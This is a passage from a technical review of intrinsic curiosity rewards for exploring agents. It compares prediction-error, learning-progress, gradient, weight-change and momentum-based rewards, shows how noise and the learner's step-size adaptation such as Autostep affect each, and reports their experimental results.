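The critic's training target is the error after the update, and the learner has already moved towards the observation by then. For the one-weight learner, the target is (1 − α)|δ|. With α = 0.5, a perfectly trained critic would therefore estimate the static's floor at 0.46, well below the true value of 0.80. Before the system removes negative values, the average reward on the static is

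0.92 − 0.46 = 0.46

which is exactly the average of α|δ|. Compared with the same-observation reward, the critic therefore leaves the average unchanged and doubles the spread, because the system now subtracts a constant from |δ| instead of halving it. Setting negative values to zero raises the average to about 0.53.

A smaller step size brings the critic's estimate closer to the true floor. With α = 0.01, the estimate is 0.79 and the leftover reward is 0.008 per look. But if the critic keeps pace with the learner, the reward for looking at the wall shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio of the static's reward to the wall's is the same as it was under the reward for raw error.

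According to Bhaskara and Wang, an estimate that is too low should correct itself, because the reward stays high, so the agent keeps returning and the critic gets more data. This works if the critic has not yet learned its target. However, the extra data cannot raise the estimate above the target, which is itself too low whenever α is fixed.

In the grid, the critic nevertheless came within 5% of the true floor on noisy cells by step 400. The kind of noise probably helped, because the pixels are binary and a model that predicts one half for each of them makes the same total error on every frame. The readings of the robot's static vary in how far they fall from the mean, so its prediction errors vary too. Even with the true floor of 0.80, setting negative values to zero would leave the robot an average reward of about a third per look, because only the unusually large errors would count.

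The agent with the critic network still spent 29% of its late steps in the noisy half, compared with 5% for the agent that had the true floor. Leftover reward on noise could explain part of the difference. The critic also reduces the reward in learnable cells, because the error after an update stays above zero there until the model has finished learning.

### Comparing two versions of the model

Hou and colleagues avoid testing the model on data it has just learned. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates the prediction learner at intervals and asks how much better the current version predicts a new observation than the previous version would have done. Keeping a copy of the previous version would allow a direct comparison. The method instead trains a second network, the error model g, on a record of the previous version's errors. The reward is

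R = g(o, a) − ε

where ε is the logarithm of the current version's mean squared error on the new observation. The term g(o, a) is the error model's estimate of the same quantity for the previous version, given the observation o before the step and the action a. The system computes ε before it trains on the new observation. On the static, neither version has an advantage once the learner has settled, so the reward averages zero if the error model is accurate.

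Both fixes train a second network to predict the learner's error, but they use its output with opposite signs. Curiosity-Critic rewards the agent when the error is larger than the second network's estimate of the error that will remain in the end, while Learning Progress Monitoring rewards it when the error is smaller than the second network's estimate of past error.

Because of the logarithm, the one-weight learner keeps earning the same reward for watching the wall even when its error is tiny. With α = 0.5, each look divides the squared error by four, which lowers its logarithm by 1.39. A fall in error from 40 to 20 therefore earns the same reward as a fall from 0.0004 to 0.0002, and this continues until the numbers reach the limits of the computer's precision. A neural network usually stops improving long before that.

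The simplest experiment uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In the predictable case, an image of a 0 is followed by the same image. In the random case, an image of a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Over five runs, the reward for improvement reached zero in both cases after about 150 training steps. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent, a method that estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and rewarded the two cases differently until then. EDT, which rewards observations far from earlier ones in the same episode, kept giving the random case a higher reward. No agent chose where to look in this test, so it shows how the rewards change but not what behaviour they produce.

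In the three-room 3D maze, which has 2,176 reachable states, agents explored without any task reward. Learning Progress Monitoring reached the most states in both noisy conditions, averaging 1,434 over ten seeds with the noisy wall and 1,340 with noise that the agent could trigger. According to the text, it also came first without noise, but according to a caption, EDT did, with 1,276 states. Learning Progress Monitoring's overall average of 1,347.6 implies that it reached about 1,269 states without noise, which agrees with the caption.

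The *MountainCar* results follow a similar pattern. Without the noise control, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.5% of the regions and came fifth out of seven methods. With it, Learning Progress Monitoring came first with 67.0%, ahead of a method based on disagreement among several models, which covered 61.0%. That lead is uncertain, because there were only five seeds and Learning Progress Monitoring had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points. The method's advantage is mainly that the noise does it little harm.

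In the Atari tests, the agents also received the game score, and noise appeared when they chose one of two added idle actions. Hou and colleagues report that their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, had the best score in four of six comparisons. Noise reduced its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The method that did best in *Space Invaders* without noise fell to a score of zero when noise was available. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Learning Progress Monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed more than 40 million to reach comparable scores.

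### A lower bound without a monotone link

Hou and colleagues also offer a theorem, which they say makes their reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. They measure information gain by how far the data move a learner's beliefs about which model is right. In the theorem, the learner begins with a probability for each possible model. The reward r is the average log error of the models, weighted by those probabilities, minus the log error of a reference model, in practice the one that fits the data best. The theorem assumes that the log-probability of the data under a model equals −c times its log error, plus a constant. It then proves that

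r ≥ (information gain) / c

and, under a further condition, that r is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

Information gain does not always increase with r. The theorem does not establish a monotone link between them, and a small example shows that there is none. Suppose a learner gives model A a probability of 90% and model B 10%, then sees 60 observations, which makes c = 30 in the paper's Gaussian case.

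- If B's mean squared error is 2.7 times A's, r is 0.10. The information gain is only 0.11, because the data confirm what the learner already believed.
- If A's error is 7% larger than B's, r is only 0.06. The information gain is 0.42, because the probability of B rises from 10% to 46%.

Both cases satisfy the theorem, but the one with the larger reward has the smaller information gain.

According to a companion theorem, the averaging is necessary because comparison with a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the learner gains information. The proof relies on an earlier model that fits the data better than the reference model. If the reference is the best-fitting model, as the paper recommends, no such model exists.

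The theorem also describes a different quantity from the one the algorithm computes. The algorithm has one set of weights at a time and averages over recorded errors, whereas the theorem averages over possible models. The theorem's reward can never be negative, but the algorithm's reward is negative whenever the prediction error on an observation exceeds the error model's estimate. The case for Learning Progress Monitoring therefore rests on its experiments and its use of observations the learner has not yet trained on.

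## Rewarding gradients and weight changes

The rewards in the previous section all measure learning by its effect on predictions. A system can instead base its reward on the size of the gradient for the latest observation, or on how far the weights move in response. This needs no second network and no second test of the learner. Because the gauge's drifting needle keeps the weights moving, the robot also keeps earning reward for watching it, whereas signed rewards for improvement average zero there.

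### One step of gradient descent

Let L(x, θ) be a learner's loss on observation x when its weights are θ, and let g be the gradient of that loss. If the weights change by a small amount Δθ, then

L(x, θ + Δθ) ≈ L(x, θ) + g · Δθ

where g · Δθ multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's change and adds up the results. This first-order expansion treats the gradient as constant over the step, so it is accurate only for small steps. Plain gradient descent sets Δθ = −αg, which gives

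weight change = ‖Δθ‖ = α‖g‖

one-step gain = L(x, θ) − L(x, θ + Δθ) ≈ α‖g‖²

If every place has the same α, the gradient norm, the weight change and the one-step gain all rise with the size of the error, so they rank any two observations in the same order. Their averages can still differ, because the gain depends on the squared error. With α = 0.5, a look at the static produces on average about three times as much weight change as a look at the gauge, but ten times as much one-step gain.

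Different step sizes separate the measures further. The table compares two one-weight learners, each with the loss ½δ².

| Measure | Formula | Error 0.2, α = 0.5 | Error 10, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | \|δ\| | 0.2 | 10 |
| Weight change | α\|δ\| | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One-step gain, first-order | αδ² | 0.02 | 1 |
| One-step gain, exact | α(1 − α/2)δ² | 0.015 | 0.995 |

A reward for weight change treats the two learners alike, although one has 50 times the error of the other. Many neural networks use optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the update to each weight according to the size of its recent gradients, so their weight changes are not simply α times the gradient.

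### The gradient norm as a reward

*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) tested the squared gradient norm as a reward for choosing training data. A bandit algorithm chose which task would supply the network's next batch of examples. One reward was "prediction gain", the same-observation improvement for a whole batch. Another was the squared gradient norm, called "gradient prediction gain", which approximates prediction gain without running the network a second time.

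Their analysis shows what goes wrong with both. Let ḡ be the average gradient over all observations from a task. To first order, one update reduces the expected loss on the whole task by α‖ḡ‖². The average gain on the batch itself is α times the average of ‖g‖², which is larger:

average prediction gain ≈ α‖ḡ‖² + α × (variance of g)

The published formula omits the α in the last term. If two tasks offer equal progress, the agent earns more from the one with more variable gradients. For the one-weight learner, the two terms are α times the reducible error and α times the noise variance. Once the estimate is correct, then, all the reward for watching the static comes from noise.

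Graves and colleagues also tested "self prediction gain", which measures the fall in loss on a fresh batch from the same task. This removes the bias, but the rewards fluctuate more because they depend on two random batches.

In one experiment, a network had to read a sequence of random bits and repeat it a given number of times. The 169 tasks covered every combination of sequence length and number of repeats from 1 to 13. Prediction gain and self prediction gain led to somewhat faster learning than choosing tasks at random, but gradient prediction gain did much worse than random choice. Irreducible noise cannot explain this, because the input fully determines the correct output. Graves and colleagues attribute the failure to bias introduced by the gradient approximation. The optimiser may have added to this bias. They trained with RMSProp, which rescales gradients much as Adam does, so the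 squared gradient norm did not approximate the gain from the step the network actually took.

Rewarding the gradient norm did not always steer training towards noisy data. In another experiment, the tasks were texts generated by eleven models of the King James Bible, ranging from almost random characters to fairly regular language. All the loss-based rewards, including gradient prediction gain, tended to move training slowly towards the more regular texts.

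### Bayesian surprise

Weight change can also be interpreted as a change in beliefs. A Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution over the quantity it estimates and updates it after each observation. Bayesian surprise measures how much the distribution changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old. Information gain is the average Bayesian surprise over possible observations, weighted by the probability the learner assigns to each.

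Suppose that the old belief is a bell curve with mean w and variance s², and the new one has mean w′ and variance s′². Then

KL = ln(s/s′) + (s′² + (w′ − w)²) / (2s²) − ½

If the variance stays the same, the logarithm is zero and s′²/(2s²) cancels the ½, which leaves

KL = (w′ − w)² / (2s²)

Bayesian surprise is then the squared weight change divided by twice the variance of the belief. Linke and colleagues use this result to justify weight change as a substitute for Bayesian surprise that takes little computation. Their formula for the case where the variance changes contains errors, but the result for a fixed variance is correct.

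Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, had already used the divergence itself as an exploration bonus. Their prediction learner is a neural network with a separate bell curve for every weight. For a small update of size λ, the part of the divergence that comes from the means is approximately

½λ² Σᵢ sᵢ²gᵢ²

where sᵢ² is the variance of the belief about weight i and gᵢ is the gradient for its mean. This is a squared gradient norm in which uncertain weights count for more. In simulated control tasks, agents with this bonus did significantly better than agents that explored by simpler methods, such as adding random noise to their actions.

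The simple formula fails when the learner becomes more certain over time, as it should on the static. Suppose that a Bayesian learner knows the noise variance σ² but starts with no information about the mean. After n looks, its estimate is the average of the readings and the variance of its belief is σ²/n. For the next look,

average weight change = 0.80σ / √(n(n + 1))

information gain = ½ ln(1 + 1/n)

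For large n, these are close to 0.80σ/n and 0.5/n, so both shrink at the same rate. But only the weight change depends on the noise level σ, so a screen whose readings are ten times as spread out produces ten times the weight change for the same information gain. The squared weight change falls as 1/n², much faster than the information gain. Dividing it by the current variance of the belief would correct both the dependence on σ and the faster decline, but the learner would then have to keep track of that variance.

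With a fixed step size, weight change no longer tracks information gain. Noise keeps moving the estimate even after hundreds of observations, when one more carries almost no information about the mean. When Linke and colleagues used fixed step sizes, both weight change and their approximation of Bayesian surprise drew the agent to the noisy targets.

In a neural network, the distance between two sets of weights is also a poor measure of how much their predictions differ. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. In such a network, multiplying all the parameters of one layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's incoming weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same, but it can greatly alter the gradient norm and the weight change.

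### Steady movement and jitter

The sizes of the weight changes add up to the length of the path the weights travel, which can be much longer than the distance between where they start and where they end. When the robot learns the value of the wall, its estimate travels 40 and ends 40 from where it began. During 100 looks at the static with α = 0.5, a settled estimate travels about 46 but typically ends only 0.65 from where it began. The size of one update is not enough to distinguish these cases, because an update of 0.3 has the same size whether the next one continues it or reverses it.

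*When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026), a paper on an optimiser for neural networks, defines a quantity that does separate the two, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = ‖average gradient‖² / (variance of the gradient)

With noisy labels, the average gradient vanishes near the best solution while single gradients keep fluctuating. A network can therefore train on a task many times and still have a low ratio for it. The average squared gradient norm is the sum of the ratio's numerator and denominator, so an agent cannot recover the ratio from that norm alone.

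Rewarding the length of a path can mislead an agent even when there is no noise and its beliefs are exactly right. Viteri and colleagues describe an agent that does not know which of 16 worlds it is in. Four independent bits identify the world, and the agent can either learn all four at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth.

If the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the 16 worlds, an agent earns 1.875 for learning all four bits at once. It earns 1 for each bit it learns separately, so learning only three bits, one at a time, earns 3. Without discounting, or with a discount factor of at least 0.9, every optimal policy therefore chooses the less informative option. Rewarding information gain correctly favours the more informative option, which yields four bits rather than three.

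### Comparing each gradient with its predecessors

To tell steady movement from jitter, a system needs a record of the direction in which the weights have been moving. Many optimisers already keep one, called momentum, which is a running average of past gradients:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

The decay rate β is close to 1, so the average covers many observations. Gradients build up in m when they keep pointing the same way and largely cancel when their direction keeps changing.

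For the one-weight learner, the errors sum to the weight's net movement divided by α, so the momentum reflects net movement, not path length. Suppose each place has its own momentum with β = 0.999, and the robot watches one place continuously with α = 0.5. On the static, the momentum is typically about 0.1% of the size of a single gradient. On the gauge, it is about 4%, because the needle wanders away from its old position even though its next movement is unpredictable. Multiplying gradient by momentum therefore makes the gauge more rewarding than the static, reversing the order that weight change gives.

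Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, build a reward on this product. Their derivation starts from the change in the length of m when one observation's gradient g enters the average. To first order, this is

change in ‖m‖ ≈ −(1 − β)‖m‖ + (1 − β)(m · g)/‖m‖

The first term is the same for every observation, so observations differ only in (m · g)/‖m‖, the part of the gradient that lies along the momentum. The final reward applies the idea to each of the d weights separately:

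R = (1/√d) Σᵢ |gᵢmᵢ/sᵢ|, with sᵢ = max(vᵢ, a²qᵢ)

Here vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient for weight i, and qᵢ is a running average of the squared weight. Dividing by sᵢ prevents weights with large gradients from dominating the sum. The constant a, set to 0.01, stops the reward from growing very large when vᵢ is tiny. The system computes all three averages from earlier batches, so it never compares an observation with an average that includes it.

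Without the absolute values and the scaling, the sum would be m · g. Substituting Δθ = −αm into the first-order expansion shows that a small step along the momentum reduces the loss on the current observation by about α(m · g). This resembles self prediction gain, because other observations determine the step. The absolute values discard the sign, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the current movement of the weights makes the prediction better or worse. Blad and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that a gradient opposing the momentum also involves weights that are changing, and that with signed values the agent would mostly seek examples that confirm the current direction.

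### Tests with noisy and scrambled labels

Blad and colleagues tested the reward on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A behaviour agent chose which images a classifier trained on next, and the classifier's training determined the intrinsic reward. They divided the ten classes into groups of one, two, three and four, and ran every method with 20 random seeds.

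In the noise test, the label was drawn at random from a group's classes every time the agent chose that group, so the four groups had 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% label noise. In the curriculum test, each image received a random label from its group once and kept it. The classifier could in principle learn all these labels, but only by memorising many of them, and the larger groups were generally harder to learn.

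The table gives the area under the classifier's loss curve during training, averaged with each group or class weighted equally. Random choice scores 1.00, and lower is better.

| Reward | Noise, MNIST | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Curriculum, MNIST | Curriculum, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prediction loss | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Squared gradient norm, outputs only | 1.13 | 1.34 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
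| Squared gradient norm, all weights | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Absolute change in a group's loss | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Gradient-Momentum Coupling | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

In the noise test, agents rewarded for prediction loss or for the gradient at the outputs spent most of their time on the noisiest group. Rewarding the gradient over all weights did much less harm. Blad and colleagues suggest that the effect of a noisy label shrinks as the gradient passes back through the network's layers. Rewarding momentum therefore had only a small advantage over rewarding the plain gradient norm, 1% on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10.

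Gradient-Momentum Coupling did about as well as random choice under noise because the agent behaved almost randomly, dividing its time nearly evenly among the groups. The method kept the agent from chasing noise without teaching it to avoid noise. One likely reason is that all groups train the same network, so the momentum built up by learnable images also multiplies the gradients of noisy ones. Late in training, the agent even visited the noise-free group slightly less than the others. By then, momentum was small for every group, but only the noise-free group also had small gradients.

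In the curriculum test, the choice of reward changed the order of learning. On CIFAR-10, an agent rewarded for prediction loss concentrated first on the group of four classes, which had the highest loss, and then on the groups of three, two and one. With Gradient-Momentum Coupling as the reward, the order was one, two, four, three, which appears to follow how fast each group's loss was falling.

Two further experiments with different classes in the groups support this reading. In one, the group of two classes started as the easiest of the larger groups and ended as the hardest. The agent visited it briefly at the start, left as its progress slowed, and returned for good about a third of the way through training, when it had little left to learn from the other groups.

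The new order did not make learning faster on CIFAR-10, where the area was 1.01, compared with 0.99 for prediction loss. On MNIST it was 4% better than random choice, but prediction loss was 8% better. An earlier version of the method, which took the absolute value once, after adding up the products for all weights, had looked more promising. *Gradient–Momentum Correlation for Intrinsic Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Blad and Loutfi, 2025) reported that it led to faster learning than random choice in a similar curriculum test.

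The size of the gradient mattered as well as its direction. One variant of the 2026 method based the reward only on the angle between the gradient and the scaled momentum. In the curriculum test, this variant's area was about five times that of random choice. Near the end of learning, both vectors are small and any remaining alignment is mostly accidental, but the variant rewards it as strongly as before.

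Blad and colleagues raised the decay rate β from 0.99 to 0.9999 with no measurable effect on the loss. A longer average brought the agent's choices closer to random. The method's only assumption about the noise is that its gradients have no lasting direction over the averaging period.

One reason for measuring weights instead of loss was that a network can learn something useful while its loss stays level or rises, but these tests did not examine that possibility. On CIFAR-10, a reward for changes in loss ranked the groups in the same order as Gradient-Momentum Coupling, though its estimates fluctuated more and the classifier learned more slowly with it.

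### A reward for turning around

The last experiment used actions with lasting effects. In MiniGrid MultiRoom, an agent must pass through a chain of rooms with closed doors and receives a task reward only when it reaches the goal in the last room. The agent sees only a small area in front of it, so turning reveals things it could not have predicted. When it turns, the forward model in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module therefore makes errors that training cannot remove. The module's inverse model makes these errors worse, as it did with the switchable television, because the visible layout helps it to recognise a turn.

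Blad and colleagues kept the module unchanged but used Gradient-Momentum Coupling instead of its prediction error as the intrinsic reward. They compared the two versions with an agent that received only the task reward, using 50 random seeds for each number of rooms.

With two rooms, exploration was easy, and the agent rewarded for prediction error did slightly worse than the one with no intrinsic reward. With three or more rooms, the new reward gave the best results. With six, the agent with no intrinsic reward never reached the goal and the agent rewarded for prediction error did hardly better, but the agent with the new reward still solved the task. The agents' movements in the six-room version fit the explanation, as the agent rewarded for prediction error spent the great majority of its steps turning, while the agent with the new reward turned less than it had in any smaller version.

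These results are stronger evidence against prediction error than for momentum. The experiment had no version that rewarded the plain gradient norm, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from momentum. Both versions also multiplied the intrinsic reward by the same coefficient, 0.0005, although the two rewards naturally differ in size. Blad and colleagues had adjusted for such differences in the image tests. They also left out Hou and colleagues' Learning Progress Monitoring because it trains a second network, which would have changed more than the reward. They expect that it could help in these mazes too.

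## How the learner changes what a reward does

For the one-weight learner, the reward for weight change is α|δ|, so it depends on the step size as well as the error. With a step size of 0.5 everywhere, the robot gets more reward from the static than from the gauge. If the learner finds a separate step size for each place, the gauge can give more reward than the static, even though the reward is still defined as α|δ|. Linke and colleagues call a prediction learner introspective if it speeds up its updates when progress is possible and slows them down when it is not. Their comparison of 14 rewards tests how much it matters whether the learner is introspective.

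### One reward, two preferences

Suppose the robot looks at one place on every step until the errors settle into a steady pattern. On the static, the average squared error is 2σ²/(2 − α). The average absolute value of a bell curve centred on zero is about 0.80 times its standard deviation, so

average weight change on the static = 0.80α √(2σ²/(2 − α))

On the gauge, each look leaves a share 1 − α of the gap between the estimate and the needle, and the needle's next movement adds ξ² to the variance of that gap. The long-run variance V therefore satisfies V = (1 − α)²V + ξ². This gives V = ξ²/(α(2 − α)) and

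average weight change on the gauge = 0.80α √(ξ²/(α(2 − α)))

The table uses the testbed's own values, σ² = 1 and ξ² = 0.1.

| Step size, static | Step size, gauge | Reward per look, static | Reward per look, gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.146 |

When the step size is 0.1 for both places, the robot receives more reward from the static. When it is 0.01 for the static and 0.5 for the gauge, the robot receives about 18 times as much reward from the gauge as from the static.

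When both places share a step size, the static gives more reward than the gauge if that step size is above ξ²/(2σ²), which is 0.05 here. A shared step size of 0.01 therefore also makes the gauge more rewarding, but the estimate then lags so far behind the needle that the typical error is 2.2, compared with 0.37 at α = 0.5.

### What an ideal learner's weight change measures

There is a general reason for the reversal. Let w be the estimate before an update and w′ the estimate after it, and suppose that w′ is the best estimate the data allow, as it is for a Bayesian learner with a correct model. The old error splits into two parts:

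μ − w = (μ − w′) + (w′ − w)

If w′ is the best estimate, the remaining error μ − w′ has no correlation with anything the learner has observed, including the size and direction of the update. When we square both sides and average, the cross term vanishes, which leaves

average (w′ − w)² = average (μ − w)² − average (μ − w′)²

The right-hand side is the improvement in squared error measured against the true mean, which the agent cannot observe. For an ideal learner, the squared weight change equals this improvement on average, and the noise has no separate effect. For a learner with a fixed step size of 0.5, the equation fails badly on the static, where the squared weight change averages 0.33 per look but the improvement is zero.

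A target can also drift and be noisy at once. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, give the best step size for a target with noise variance 1 and drift variance ξ²:

α = (−ξ² + √(ξ⁴ + 4ξ²)) / 2

The best step size is zero for a target that never moves and 0.27 for a gauge with ξ² = 0.1 and noisy readings. With that step size, the noisy gauge earns the robot a weight-change reward of 0.25 per look. A gauge without noise earns the same reward with its best step size of 1. Noise makes the errors larger and the best step size smaller, and these two effects on weight change cancel exactly.

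Real learners only approximate this ideal, so Linke and colleagues place learners on a scale of introspection, from one that updates at random to a Bayesian learner.

### How Autostep finds a step size

The robot has no access to σ² or ξ², so its learners have to set their step sizes from their errors. *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (Sutton, 1992) introduced Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD), which also learns the logarithm of the step size by gradient descent.

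Let h be the rate at which the estimate w changes as log α increases. Differentiating the learner's update rule gives

h ← (1 − α)h + αδ

The derivative of the loss ½δ² with respect to log α is −δh, so a step of gradient descent adds a multiple of δh to log α.

h is a fading memory of recent errors. When the estimate lags behind the needle, the errors tend to have the same sign, so δh is mostly positive and the step size grows. On the static, the errors keep changing sign, and the average of δh is −ασ²/(2 − α)². This is negative for every step size, so α keeps shrinking. However, *MetaOptimize* (2024), which presents a more general method, points out that IDBD and its extensions overlook how changes in the step size affect the update rule. For the one-weight learner, the formula for h is exact only while α stays constant.

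A more practical problem is choosing the meta learning rate κ, which sets how fast the step size changes. When Degris and colleagues varied the size of the target weights in a test problem from 0.1 to 10, the best value of κ for IDBD shifted by five orders of magnitude. Mahmood developed Autostep in *Automatic Step-size Adaptation in Incremental Supervised Learning* (2010) so that one value of κ would work across very different problems.

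In the version that Linke and colleagues used, each learner starts with α = 1, h = 0 and a scale n = 1. At each look, it goes through these steps:

1. Multiply the new error δ by the memory h.
2. Update the scale: n ← max(|δh|, n + 0.0001α(|δh| − n)). The scale jumps up to match an unusually large product and otherwise changes very slowly.
3. Update the step size: α ← min(α exp(κδh/n), 0.5).
4. Update the memory with the new step size: h ← (1 − α)h + αδ.
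5. Update the estimate: w ← w + αδ.

For example, when α = 0.1, h = 0.2, n = 1 and κ = 0.1, an error of 1 raises the step size to 0.102 because it has the same sign as the memory. An error of −1 lowers the step size to 0.098.

Dividing by n makes κ independent of the units of the data. It also limits the effect of any single error, because |δh| can never exceed n. With κ = 0.1, one look changes the step size by at most about 10%. The cap of 0.5 is a stricter version of a check in Mahmood's algorithm. That check stops an update from overshooting the latest observation and would limit the one-weight learner to α = 1.

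The three places lead to different outcomes:

- **Wall:** The errors all have the same sign, so the step size stays at the cap. Once the error reaches zero, δh is zero too and α stops changing. The weight change vanishes because there is no error left, even though the step size is still high.
- **Gauge:** The average of δh is positive for every step size below 1, so α stays near the cap.
- **Static:** The step size declines towards zero, and the weight change declines with it.

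With κ = 0.1 and n close to 1, the formula for the average of δh implies that the static's step size takes roughly 110 looks to fall from 0.5 to 0.17, the point where the static starts to yield less reward than a gauge that the robot watches constantly. Reaching 0.01 takes about 3,800 looks, so the order of the rewards reverses long before the learner has stopped responding to noise. More widely spread readings delay the reversal. If the spread were ten times as large, the step size would have to fall to about 0.018, which would take nearly twenty times as many looks.

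Mahmood tested Autostep on three simulated problems and on predicting six of a robot's sensor signals, then on six further robot problems chosen after the algorithm was finished. Setting κ to 0.01 gave close to the best performance on all of them.

### Fourteen rewards and four targets

Linke and colleagues' first test ran for 50,000 steps with one constant target, one drifting target and two noisy ones. They compared learners that used a fixed step size between 1/128 and 1/4 with learners that used Autostep. For each reward, they tuned the settings of the behaviour agent, the learners and the reward together. Across all their experiments, they ran over 50,000 configurations 200 times each and reported the configuration with the lowest error, so the results show each reward close to its best.

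The paper leaves four of the 14 rewards out of its results because they performed so poorly: the absolute error, the positive part of the error, the variance of the error, and the signed change in the variance of the predictions. Among the remaining ten, *expected error* is the absolute value of a running average of the signed errors, so errors in opposite directions cancel. *Unexpected demon error* divides that average by the standard deviation of the errors ("demon" is an older name for one of many prediction learners working in parallel). *Variance of prediction* measures how much the learner's estimates have varied, and *uncertainty change* is the absolute change in that variance. *Step-size change* is meaningful only when the step size can change.

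The table shows where the agent mostly looked in the long run.

| Reward | With a fixed step size | With Autostep |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change | Distracted by the noisy targets | Drifting target |
| Bayesian surprise (approximate) | Distracted by the noisy targets | Drifting target |
| Unexpected demon error | Drifting target | Drifting target |
| Uncertainty change | Drifting target | Drifting target |
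| Variance of prediction | Drifting target | Drifting target |
| Expected error | Drifting target | All targets about equally |
| Error derivative | Drifting target on average, but runs varied | All targets about equally |
| Squared error | Noisy targets | Noisy targets |

Autostep roughly halved the prediction error for every reward. With Autostep, weight change gave the lowest root mean squared error, at 0.108, followed by unexpected demon error at 0.109, uncertainty change at 0.110, the error derivative at 0.124 and squared error at 0.292.

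Among the reasonable rewards, the choice of learner mattered more than the choice of reward, since the error derivative's result was only 15% worse than weight change's. A bad reward could still increase error by more than a good learner reduced it. With squared error as the reward, the system ended with 2.7 times the error it had with weight change.

With Autostep, however, the agent's preference for the drifting target was weaker than with the best rewards and fixed step sizes, because the agent spent longer on the noisy targets while their step sizes were falling. A lower κ slowed this fall, but the agent still ended up with the right preference.

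Unexpected demon error differs from expected error only in being divided by the standard deviation. The two rewards behaved alike with fixed step sizes but not with Autostep. With a long averaging period, expected error kept rewarding the large early errors on the constant target. With a short one, it rewarded the noisy targets, and no setting in between made the drifting target most attractive. Unexpected demon error avoided this problem, a success that Linke and colleagues call "perhaps a bit accidental". The estimated variance of the drifting target starts low and takes many steps to rise, so dividing by the standard deviation inflates the reward for watching that target.

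An agent may also look at every target equally often because of how the reward's settings were chosen. Looking equally often gives a lower error than watching noise, so when no setting leads to the right preference, a search for the lowest error will tend to select settings under which the reward has little influence.

### Good behaviour from a slow learner

The error derivative compares average errors over two windows, and its results depended heavily on the window lengths. Linke and colleagues report that, with fixed step sizes, only one of twelve window settings produced the right behaviour, although the window lengths they list allow fifteen valid pairs. The successful setting used averages of about 1,000 errors, offset by 100. Even with this setting, the right behaviour disappeared when they replaced the gradient bandit with Dynamic Thompson Sampling.

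The result also depended on slow learning. The best fixed step size for this reward was 1/32. Smaller step sizes made the agent prefer the drifting target more strongly but increased its prediction error, while larger ones made it choose all the targets almost equally often.

The one-weight formulas show why. With the successful windows, a robot that watches only the static earns about 0.016 per look, whatever the step size. A robot that watches only the gauge earns roughly eight times as much if α = 1/32, because the estimate falls far behind the needle and catches up again, and the squared error rises and falls slowly enough to register in the windows. If α = 0.5, the learner follows the needle so closely that its squared error stays near 0.13, and the reward for watching the gauge drops to about 0.003. Better learning therefore removes the reward signal that correctly sent the robot to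 the gauge. Consistent with this, none of the window settings worked with Autostep.

The slow learner seems better if the system is judged only by where it looks, but its predictions are worse. Its typical error on the gauge is 1.3 at α = 1/32, compared with 0.37 at α = 0.5. Any experiment that evaluates an intrinsic reward by the behaviour it produces could be misled in this way, because behaviour that looks sensible may depend on predictions being worse than they need to be.

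### Targets that change without warning

In the second test, the targets exchanged roles after 50,000 steps and the experiment continued for another 100,000. One noisy target and the constant target began to drift, the drifting target became noisy, and the other noisy target became constant. The agent was not told about the change. After the switch, the best policy was to divide most looks equally between the two drifting targets.

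With fixed step sizes, the error derivative led to nearly equal choice among all four targets throughout. Unexpected demon error had trouble separating the drifting target from the constant one before the switch, and afterwards it sent the agent mainly to one of the two drifting targets. Slower learning again improved the look of the behaviour at the expense of the predictions:

| Reward | Error with step size 1/128 | Error with step size 1/4 |
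|---|---|---|
| Error derivative | 0.650 | 0.300 |
| Unexpected demon error | 1.376 | 0.313 |

With Autostep, weight change and approximate Bayesian surprise led to sensible choices both before and after the switch. The switch was a harder test of the learner than of the reward, because a target that had been noisy for 50,000 steps would have a very small step size when it began to drift. Autostep changes the step size by multiplication, so the step size can recover quickly. With κ = 0.1, it could in principle rise from 0.001 to 0.5 in just over 60 looks.

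### Eight targets and a better test of the rewards

The first test showed little difference between weight change and its closest rivals, so the third used eight targets: three with different amounts of noise, two that drifted at different rates, two that stayed constant and one that jumped. On each step, the jumping target had a 0.5% chance of moving by about 10. Its jumps took it up towards 50, then down towards −50, repeatedly. All learners used Autostep, and the results are averages over 400 runs.

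Of all the rewards, weight change gave the lowest error and the fastest learning, and the agent using it did significantly better than one that chose uniformly at random. It first chose the constant targets, where its initial errors were large, and then the two noisiest ones. Eventually it settled on the jumping target and, somewhat less often, the two drifting ones.

Approximate Bayesian surprise and variance of prediction did worse than uniform choice. With both, the agent eventually chose the jumping target almost every time, which made its predictions for the drifting targets worse. With unexpected demon error, the agent also chose the jumping target too often, and its prediction error was rising towards the end. Step-size change was statistically indistinguishable from uniform choice.

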